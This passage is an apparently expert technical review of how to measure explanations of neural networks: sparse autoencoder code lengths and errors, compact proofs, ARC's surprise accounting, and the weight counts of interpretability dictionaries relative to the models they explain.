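The experiment covers 288 block-sparse featurizers of three kinds, trained on activations from DINOv3's final layer with different numbers of blocks, block sizes and sparsity levels. One kind, the Grassmannian, requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular. At 20% distortion, its codes are shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and at every dictionary width and sparsity level, blocks give shorter codes than single directions. In a separate measurement, Fel and colleagues allow blocks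 of up to 16 dimensions, and the average block makes substantial use of only about three.

The advantage is less clear for the plain version, which does not constrain the directions within a block. Its best block size is between one and three, so single directions sometimes do as well. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and their grid of block sizes is coarse, so they advise readers to trust the direction of the effect rather than any particular number. Their main comparison holds the number of blocks fixed, which gives a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks three times as many directions as the SAE. The fourth term adds a penalty for those extra directions, but its size depends on $N$.

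It's also unclear whether blocks are easier for a reader to understand. The directions inside a block are arbitrary, since rotating them leaves the block's output unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore run a principal component analysis on each block's output and interpret the resulting axes. The reader gets a small map to study instead of a label. One map of a curve's orientation is surely better than dozens of labels for slightly different angles, but the extra dimensions don't help with a concept that is either present or absent.

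### When a GPT-2 dictionary pays for itself

The same accounting can show how many tokens a dictionary must encode before it saves as many bits as its own description takes. In the GPT-2 example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, the SAE takes 1,405 bits per token, or about 1,100 if the order of the active latents is not encoded. An ideal dense code that explains the same 93% of the variance takes about 1,473 bits per token, if the activations are Gaussian and vary equally in every direction. The break-even calculation that follows is not in their paper.

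The SAE saves 69 bits per token with ordering included, and 371 without it. Its decoder has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million weights, which take 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. The break-even point is therefore about 2.2 million tokens with ordering included, and 0.4 million without it.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a dense code can exploit this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives figures for block 6 of GPT-2, which is close to the layer in the example. These figures exclude the direction with the most variance, for reasons explained below. The next 64 principal components account for 46% of the remaining variance, compared with 8% if it were spread equally. Even if the variance is uniform within those 64 directions and within the other 703, the dense code needs only about 1,290 bits. Any unevenness within either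 group would shorten it further.

Giving common latents shorter names can also shorten the SAE's code. The figure of 1,100 bits comes from treating all latents as equally common. If, for example, a tenth of the latents account for nine tenths of the activity, naming the active latents takes about 490 bits instead of 650, and the total falls to about 940.

| Dense code | SAE code | Bits saved per token | Tokens to break even |
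|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance: 1,473 | Ordered: 1,405 | 69 | 2.2 million |
| Equal variance: 1,473 | Unordered: 1,102 | 371 | 0.4 million |
| Unequal variance: 1,286 | Ordered: 1,405 | −119 | Never |
| Unequal variance: 1,286 | Unordered: 1,102 | 183 | 0.8 million |
| Unequal variance: 1,286 | Unordered, unequal frequencies: 941 | 345 | 0.4 million |

A dense code that exploits unequal variance also has to send its principal directions, but these take only about 3% as many bits as the SAE's decoder. The dense figures are theoretical limits, though, while the SAE figures describe codes that are easy to build. Rounding each number and compressing the result would take roughly a quarter of a bit more per number than the dense limit, or about 190 bits more per token. So with any sensible code, the dictionary probably saves more bits than it takes to send, and does so within a modest amount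 of text. Delisle and Tan train their own SAEs on a small run of 5 million tokens. However, this saving is only relative to other ways of sending this one layer's activations, not to the network's weights.

All of this depends on which tokens the 93% covers. Many language models produce *massive activations*, extremely large values at a few token positions, often the first. In GPT-2's block 6, Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for 96.7% of the variance across all tokens, but the largest direction accounts for only 3.9% if the first position in each text is left out. If the 93% target applied to all tokens, a dense code could meet it by sending a rough value for that one direction, at under 3 bits per token. An SAE that used over a thousand bits for the same score would look extremely inefficient, but the score would be a poor basis for comparison because it would mostly measure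 how well each method reconstructed that one direction.

### What the error contains

The residual might be noise, or it might have structure that a better explanation could describe concisely. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the errors of publicly available SAEs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them, and tested the regressions on the rest.

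The size of the error was very predictable. A linear function of the original activation explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error vector's squared length in nearly all cases. The vector itself was harder to predict, with 15% to 72% of its variance explained, depending on the SAE. Wider SAEs had less predictable error vectors. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that a large SAE reconstructed badly.

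Engels and colleagues call the part of the error the regression predicts *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same. Their explanation is that linear error includes many features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and nonlinear error comes largely from inaccuracies the SAE introduces.

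Two further experiments give this some support. In the first, the researchers trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma SAE. The SAE for nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are in the expected direction but small. In the second, they built artificial activations from known SAE directions and added controlled amounts of noise. Their estimate of the error introduced by the SAE correlated at 0.90 with the amount they had added. The same procedure did not work on sums of random vectors, so it depends on the data resembling real activations.

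These regressions predict the error from the original activation, which the receiver doesn't have, so they don't show that a predictable error takes fewer bits to send. Only information the receiver already has can shorten the message. Engels and colleagues tried one such source, the SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the network, which predicted between 6% and 10% of the total error. By the residual formula, removing 10% of the variance saves at most 0.08 bits per direction, or about 270 bits per token for the 3,584-dimensional activations of Gemma 2 9B. The saving is worthwhile if the sender is transmitting those reconstructions anyway.

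A slower, more accurate way of choosing the active latents for a fixed dictionary reduced the total error by 3% to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part. So a better encoder alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least with these dictionaries.

Later work partly agrees with this division. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained only on clinical text had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma model, and that a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if a narrower subject lets the dictionary learn more of the missing linear features. The physical interpretation of the leftover error is less certain. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities, and that a dense component in the activations has been proposed as an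 explanation but not identified in a trained model.

Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a small dense channel for structure that sparse latents handle badly. Delisle and Tan's *bypass* method is a minimal version of this. It removes the direction with the most variance, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the removed part back as one extra number. Bypass helped most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it reduced the error outside that direction by 34%. An ordinary SAE for this model uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on that one direction whenever a massive activation occurs. Nearly all of the improvement remained when they removed one latent to make room for the extra number. In the other models the error fell by only 1% to 5%, so handling one dense direction separately fixes a specific waste of bits but leaves most of the residual unchanged.

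### Different prices for the same error

Squared error is the easiest penalty for reconstruction error to calculate. Researchers usually divide it by the total variance of the activations to get the *fraction of variance unexplained*. Errors of the same size then get the same penalty in every direction, whether or not later layers use the information in that direction.

Other measures assess the damage to the network's behaviour. *Added cross-entropy* is how much worse the network predicts the next token when researchers replace its activations with the reconstructions. They often convert this to *cross-entropy recovered*, a percentage on which the original network scores 100 and a network with the activations deleted scores 0. *KL divergence* compares the network's full probability distributions over the next token before and after the replacement, instead of checking them against the actual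 text. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, whereas added cross-entropy can be zero or negative if helpful changes offset or outweigh harmful ones.

The *share of pretraining compute recovered* is the computation needed to train an ordinary language model to the damaged model's loss, divided by the computation used to train the original. Researchers also use this scale for weight decompositions. It requires a scaling law that relates loss to computation. The same damage looks much worse on this scale than as a percentage of the loss, because the last small improvements in a language model's loss take the most computation.

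The table applies most of these measures to two SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained. The first three rows are their measurements. The last two are rough calculations, which assume that deleting the activations would raise the loss to 11 nats and that loss falls in proportion to the 0.05 power of compute. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

| Measure | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 99.56% | 99.96% |
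| Variance explained outside the largest direction | 85.9% | 67.0% |
| Added cross-entropy, nats per token | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Cross-entropy recovered | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Pretraining compute recovered | 67% | 41% |

The Qwen SAE has the higher score for variance explained but does worse on every other measure. Its bypass version raises the variance explained by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point, to 99.98%, but reduces the added cross-entropy by 44%. The largest direction affects variance explained more in some publicly released dictionaries than in others. Delisle and Tan found that excluding this direction roughly doubles the unexplained fraction for Google's Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, but typically raises it by only 2% to 5% for the earlier Gemma Scope, for Llama Scope and for OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

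Damage to behaviour works better as a limit that every explanation has to meet before lengths are compared than as a term added to the description length. Cross-entropy and KL divergence can both be expressed in bits, so the sum can be computed, but minimizing it would favour deleting the activations. Under the assumption above, deletion would add only about 10 bits per token to the loss, compared with 0.12 for the GPT-2 SAE in the table. It would also save the thousand or so bits that the latents require.

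Massive activations are only one reason why a small squared error can do a lot of damage. Later layers are sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others, so the effect of an error also depends on its direction. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that SAE errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length do, and called them pathological. According to Engels and colleagues, follow-up studies found that the difference disappears if the random change points along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors thus seem no more harmful than other changes in directions that the network uses. They looked worse in the earlier comparison because it used random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

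Two dictionaries can have the same squared error and the same L0, the usual measures, and still preserve different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with a two-dimensional example in which one reconstruction distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second by the same amount. The reconstruction that distorts the second coordinate is better for anyone who needs to read the first.

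Deshpande then trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2's block 8, with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. One SAE in each pair had an additional training objective that rewards preserving the results of linear regressions on the activations. In three pairs, this reduced the distortion of those results by about 11%, with equal or very slightly lower squared error. The average KL divergence on ordinary text also stayed within the limit set for the test. But the modified SAEs did worse on a standard task in which the model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. An average over ordinary text can hide damage to a particular behaviour, so explaining that behaviour requires measuring the error on it directly.

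## Proof length and surprise as measures of understanding

Codes for activations consider a network's behaviour only to limit how much a reconstruction may degrade it. Other theories start from the behaviour itself, such as the fact that a network answers correctly 99.9% of the time. Anyone can establish such a fact without insight by running the network on every possible input, but this takes a lot of work. These theories measure an explanation by how much of that work it saves, or by how much less surprising it makes the result.

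### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound *b* on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. A good proof is short and puts *b* close to the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute *b* from the weights.

Their test network is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP layer. It reads four integers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The mechanism is simple. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the attention head have little effect.

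A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, sequences. At the other extreme, an empty proof establishes that the accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof | Certified accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
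| Sub-cubic, attention simplified | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cruder sums | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, direct path crudely simplified | 0.0003% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof relies on how attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which have the same largest and final numbers and at most one other number, it must also be right on the full sequence. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The proof takes about four million times less work than brute force and lowers certified accuracy by less than five percentage points.

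The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They group the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst member of each group. They also bound the network's contributions one at a time, which can combine worst cases that never occur together, such as one term's when the maximum is 40 and another's when it is 12. Moving the average of one term into the other before taking the worst cases avoids much of this problem and roughly doubles the certified accuracy, from 34.9% to 70.2%, for about the same work. This helps because the researchers already know which terms barely vary.

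The last column counts the free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's structural assumptions are right. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ because it treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each sequence. The network has only 8,320 parameters. By this rough comparison, the cubic proof leaves about twice that many unexplained, the basic sub-cubic proof leaves about as many, and only the version with simplified attention leaves clearly fewer. So even for a tiny network whose algorithm fits in a sentence, understanding the network mostly reduces the computation a proof needs, rather than the storage needed to describe the network's behaviour.

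The accuracy of the understanding behind a proof matters, as well as the amount. Among proofs that use the same simplification of attention, the bound tends to be tighter for copies of the network that fit the simplification better. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this fit accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

### Why small errors ruin a proof

The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. One simple pattern in the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole product with that pattern introduces little error. But multiplying the matrices out makes the proof longer. Simplifying each matrix separately avoids that work, but the error bound must then allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that this bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large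 for the proof to certify anything useful.

The gap between the typical error and the worst case can grow quickly from layer to layer. Suppose a number in one layer is the sum of 100 errors, each +1 or −1 at random. The total is typically around 10, but a proof that uses no pattern in the errors must allow for 100. If the next layer adds up 100 such totals with random signs, the typical error is around 100 and the worst case is 10,000. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such noise does not build up, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks.

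Follow-up work has had some success on small problems. Earlier researchers had worked out the algorithm that small networks use for modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), but not how the MLP layer carries it out. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as a form of numerical integration and supports this with a formal proof. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of modular addition, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

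*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary that reconstructs several layers from one set of latents, and the paper gives a general recipe for turning one into a proof. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the bound on the reconstruction error at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \text{new error at layer } l,$$

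where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Part of the new error arises because several latents feed into the same neuron, whose nonlinear response depends on all of them together.

For a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the recipe gives informative bounds for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. The interaction error is still useful as a training penalty. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent supplies about 30% of what reaches a neuron. The penalty raises this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. In one test on the middle layer, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty should make later proofs easier, although it hasn't yet led to one for a language model.

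### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the compact-proofs project, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Jacob Hilton, June 2024) proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These treat a system as having no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and they give a best guess that new discoveries may overturn. For instance, if we treat the digits of π as random, our best guess is that a tenth of them are zeros. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the max-of-four network that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

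A best guess can't be scored by proof length and tightness, so ARC adds up two kinds of surprise, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts how often the explanation "just worked out" for no stated reason, or equivalently how many free choices it contains. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

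ARC's worked example is a circuit of 15 AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. Two trees of seven gates each read the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
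| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, every output is like a coin toss that came up TRUE, which adds one bit for each of the 256 inputs.

The final gate could have been an AND, so noticing that it is an OR adds one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE output carries only log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits of surprise.

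Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the NOT gates follow a pattern across these pairs. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of the 15 pairs could have matched or differed, so the pattern adds 15 bits. The pattern also makes paired signals start as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. A pair of gates preserves this opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and removes it if they are the same. If we assume random gates, the correlation halves at each of three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

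The last pattern is that every AND in the top half corresponds to an OR in the bottom half, and every OR to an AND. With seven pairs of gates, this adds seven bits. By De Morgan's laws, the bottom half is now the negation of the top half. Any statement joined by OR to its own negation is true, so no surprise remains.

The NOT pattern reduces surprise by 15.08 bits but lengthens the proof by 15, so it looks almost worthless when it is found. Yet the final explanation depends on it. An automated search that kept only steps with a clear immediate benefit could easily miss the best explanation.

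The circuit takes 45 bits to write down under the same assumptions, one for each of the 15 gates and one for each of the 30 wires that may have a NOT. The explanation takes only 23 bits because the other 22 choices don't affect the result. Hilton chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it, so there is no further deliberate pattern to find. More generally, ARC compares total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

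By this measure, if a network has memorised a list of facts, a lookup table of those facts is a good enough explanation as long as no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network has instead learned a general rule, an explanation that uses the rule should have a lower total than the table, which would make the table inadequate.

### Relation to description length and the choice of reference class

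The formula closely resembles a two-part code, but surprise accounting has a different purpose from minimum description length (MDL), which selects a model for data. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting is used to explain why the complicated circuit we have always outputs TRUE, so replacing it with a simpler one doesn't help.

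Both methods need a prior assumption about what is likely. For the circuit, each gate is assumed equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is assumed to have a NOT gate half the time. ARC calls this a *reference class*, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If each gate could be any of the 16 functions of two inputs, noticing the final gate would add four bits instead of one, and so would noticing each of the seven gate pairs. The total for the same observations would be 47 bits instead of 23.

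That change leaves the full explanation far ahead, but the ranking of explanations with closer scores can reverse. If NOT gates appeared on a quarter of wires instead of half, the NOT pattern would add about 16.1 bits, more than the 15.08 it saves, so the second explanation in the table would be better than the third. ARC wants to allow several reference classes at once, including subjective ones that match no exact probability distribution. It said in 2024 that it had not resolved how to choose among them. It isn't obvious what a typical network with billions of parameters would be, since training makes some weights far more likely than others.

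### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* applied this standard to trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC counts a network as fully understood when an estimate of its performance, deduced from its structure, has no more total surprise than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Because the weights can't contain more bits of optimisation than their own length in bits, an explanation with more surprise than that length is not a full understanding by this definition.

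The networks that ARC studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The smallest reads two numbers, has 10 parameters and makes about one error in 13,000. Its output is a piecewise linear function, and ARC checked the pieces one by one:

- The signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them added 14 bits.
- Comparing two coefficients in each of four regions added 4 bits.
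- In two other regions, the coefficients had to agree to about one part in 2¹¹, which added 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits, compared with 160 bits to store the network at 16 bits per parameter. The calculation also predicts the error rate. ARC considers this a full understanding, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal.

The same method doesn't extend to deeper networks, where the number of linear regions, and so the total surprise, grows exponentially. ARC handled a 32-parameter network by exploiting approximate symmetries, and thinks it more or less understands that network. It did not succeed with a 432-parameter network that reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found that five of this network's 16 neurons compute things like the largest number so far, or the largest with one recent number left out, and used this idea to build a larger network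 by hand that is 99% accurate. But the other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the original network's accuracy well.

ARC still calls the explanation incomplete, although labels for five neurons and a working imitation would look like good progress in most interpretability papers. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) still described these models as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

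### Competing with random sampling

Partly because total surprise is hard to work with, ARC now mostly uses a more practical test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that for every network there is an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The algorithm must be *mechanistic*, meaning it deduces the answer from the network's structure. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the algorithm checks. Sampling would give an estimate near 1. A mechanistic estimate changes only by the contribution of those 100 inputs, because nothing in the known structure links them to the rest.

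An explanation could succeed trivially by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for a whole family of randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation may grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC therefore does not rely on two of the usual reasons for wanting a simple explanation, smaller size and easier reading. The explanation could still save computation, and for rare events the saving could be enormous. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, someone who knows this can estimate its probability from about three million samples, whereas plain sampling would need around 10¹⁸.

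The main success so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives a method that beats sampling in theory and in experiments. The method, which ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input. But a random network has no learned structure to explain, and ARC admitted in June 2026 that it did not fully understand a single non-trivial example with structure. Its best guess was that an explanation should be a kind of compression, which describes the process that would make a network's unusual weights look typical. That would amount to finding a suitable reference class for each network.

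### Compressive refinement and explanatory optimism

ARC is willing to accept explanations that humans can't understand. Gauderis and colleagues instead account for the human reader by splitting an explanation's length into two parts. *Representation complexity* is the length needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and *interpretation complexity* is the length needed to describe what those parts mean to a particular reader.

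A *compressive refinement* rewrites the network as different parts that compute the same function, without increasing the representation complexity. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million entries. If it is a sum of ten patterns, each given by two vectors, 20,000 numbers describe it exactly. The rewritten network has a shorter description, but a reader might find the ten patterns harder to understand than the original neurons. Gauderis and colleagues show that a refinement shortens the total only if it saves at least as much representation complexity as it adds in interpretation complexity.

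Nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity directly, so the hope is that the two are correlated. Gauderis and colleagues draw on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, the *weak principle of explanatory optimism*, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system if the complexity of its knowledge is below some limit. The intuition is that a network succeeds by exploiting regularities in its task, and that people often use the same regularities as concepts. Compression should then remove redundancy and leave parts that people recognise.

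The formal results don't assume this conjecture. They show that compression always helps if the chosen code gives shorter lengths to networks that are easier to interpret. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the condition. Gauderis and colleagues add that if a network has no simpler interpretation, compression with such a code will fail, and the failure will reveal the problem. That holds only if the code does track ease of interpretation. A code that gives shorter lengths to sparse networks could compress a network very well into sparse parts that nobody understands, and the problem wouldn't show up in the bit count.

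They also argue that the number of parts should stay manageable, citing a theorem that every efficiently computable function breaks down into small pieces whose number grows only polynomially. These functions include pseudorandom number generators, though, so a manageable number of simple pieces doesn't guarantee an explanation that a person can use.

### What theory can settle about large models

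These theories are most useful for judging an existing explanation. A researcher who claims to understand a behaviour can try to derive its frequency from the proposed mechanism and compare the result with the frequency measured by sampling, even if nobody agrees on a reference class. By this test, researchers understand large models very poorly. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, points out in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the rate at which GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves randomly generated mathematics problems is easy to measure, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works.

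Whether good explanations of such models exist is still a matter of judgement. Christiano thinks they very likely do, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising regularity they have studied. ARC also needs finding an explanation to be not much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

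Failure to find a short explanation wouldn't show that none exists, because no general procedure can identify the shortest description of an object. Some short explanations may also be impossible to recover in practice. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network wouldn't uncover the original algorithm, however simple it was. ARC therefore plans to build its explanations during training, as the structure forms. There is no evidence that ordinary training scrambles weights this thoroughly, but because it might, inspecting the weights isn't guaranteed to be enough.

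A good score also does not show that an explanation is the only one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists as an open question whether researchers should expect a unique mechanistic description or accept several. Proof length and total surprise can rank two explanations of the same behaviour, but they give no reason to prefer one if both score equally well.

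## How large dictionaries and replacement models are beside the networks they explain

Nobody can yet compute the proof length or total surprise of an explanation of a large language model. Counting the explanation's weights is much easier and gives a rough measure of how much storage it needs.

### Counting rules

An SAE with $D$ latents for activation vectors of $d$ numbers has two matrices, an encoder and a decoder, with $dD$ entries each. It therefore has about $2dD$ weights, plus a few biases. A transcoder for one MLP layer has the same shape and the same number of weights. (Both matrices count here, unlike in the message lengths of earlier sections, because a replacement model has to work out for itself which latents are active.)

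An ordinary MLP layer with $h$ neurons has $2dh$ weights. Many current language models use a *gated* design, which adds a second input matrix for a total of $3dh$. A transcoder is smaller than a gated layer only if it has fewer than 1.5 latents per neuron. Researchers usually want many more latents than neurons, so most transcoders are larger than the layers they replace.

A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to. With $L$ layers of $D$ latents each, the first layer's latents need $L$ decoders, the second layer's need $L-1$, and so on down to one. Adding the $L$ encoders gives

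$$dD\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = dD\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}$$

weights. At a fixed number of latents per layer, the size grows roughly with the square of the depth. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe the same growth in their dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest of the five models.

Ameisen and colleagues' estimates of training compute roughly agree with this rule. They estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B on 3 billion tokens takes 6.9 × 10²¹ operations. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that implies about 380 billion weights, while the rule gives about 400 billion. Gemma 2 9B itself has 9.2 billion parameters.

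However, comparing transcoders with the same number of latents is a little unfair to cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder needs far fewer latents than a set of per-layer transcoders to perform equally well. With equal training compute, the cross-layer transcoder did about as well or better, depending on the measure.

### Stored weights and active weights

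The table applies these rules to some published dictionaries. "Active" weights are the weights of latents that are active on the current token. The ratios for ordinary transcoders are relative to the MLP layer they replace. An SAE doesn't replace any weights, so the ratio in the GPT-2 row is relative to the whole network. The cross-layer rows also use the whole network, which makes their ratios somewhat too low because these transcoders replace only the MLP layers.

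| Explanation | Compared with | Stored weights | Ratio | Active weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 SAEs, 25,000 latents each | GPT-2 small, 124 million | 461 million | 3.7 | 1.2 million | 0.01 |
| Transcoder, 16,384 latents | One Gemma 3 4B MLP layer, 79 million | 84 million | 1.1 | 0.5 million | 0.007 |
| Transcoder, 262,144 latents | The same layer | 1.34 billion | 17 | 0.5 million | 0.007 |
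| Cross-layer, 16 × 65,536 latents | Llama-3.2-1B, 1.24 billion | 20.4 billion | 17 | Under 31 million | Under 0.03 |
| Cross-layer, 26 × 98,000 latents | Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion | 85 billion | 33 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SAE, 16 million latents | GPT-4, size secret | 32 million × width | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| SAE, 34 million latents | Claude 3 Sonnet, size secret | 68 million × width | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
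| Cross-layer, 30 million latents | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size secret | Over 60 million × width | Unknown | 235 latents | Unknown |

The GPT-2 row assumes that every layer has a dictionary like the one in the example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, with 65 latents active.

For Gemma 3 4B, the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page gives a width of 2,560, 10,240 neurons per layer and 34 layers. With three matrices per MLP layer, the MLP and attention weights total 3,209 million, the same as the non-embedding count in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). This match confirms that the MLP layers are gated. The active counts assume 100 latents per token, the higher of the two targets that McDougall and colleagues used for their all-layer set.

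Draye, Palit and colleagues trained the Llama transcoder in *CLT-Forge* (2026), and its L0 fell below 100 during training. The upper limit in the table allows for 100 active latents in every layer. The last row with a known ratio uses the width of an open transcoder from Neuronpedia's *8-CLT-HP* page and the model dimensions from *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025).

Even the narrowest Gemma transcoder is slightly larger than the layer it replaces. A full set of the wide ones, one for each of the 34 layers, has 45.6 billion weights, while the entire language model has 3.9 billion. McDougall and colleagues' widest SAEs for this model each have about a million latents, and therefore about 5.4 billion weights, so a dictionary for a single layer can also be larger than the whole network. Other projects have similar proportions. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via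 Its Computational Graph* (2025), each transcoder for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 latents and a width of 4,096, which gives it 1.07 billion weights, more than an eighth of the whole model.

The explanation looks much smaller when only active latents are counted. A hundred latents of the wide Gemma transcoder have 0.7% as many weights as the MLP layer, which uses all of its weights on every token. This is the best quantitative case for calling the explanation simpler, but it leaves out the work of finding those hundred latents. The encoder has to compute a value for all 262,144 latents, which takes over eight times as many multiplications as the original layer. Draye and colleagues save time by looking up only the active latents' decoder vectors, but they can do this only after the encoder has run.

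Some transcoders also have a part that is always active. McDougall and colleagues trained versions with an *affine skip connection*, a matrix that adds a linear function of the layer's input directly to its output. This lowers the reconstruction error at a given L0, because the latents no longer have to reproduce the linear part of the layer. For Gemma 3 4B, the matrix has 6.6 million weights, which is small beside the transcoder's 1.34 billion. But all of them are active on every token, and they outnumber the weights of the hundred active latents by 13 to 1. L0 counts only active latents, so it leaves these weights out. Including them raises the transcoder's active weights from 0.7% to 9% of the number in the layer.

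### The largest dictionaries

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained the GPT-4 dictionary at OpenAI and described it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024. No larger dictionary seems to have appeared since. Ameisen and colleagues trained the 30-million-latent transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

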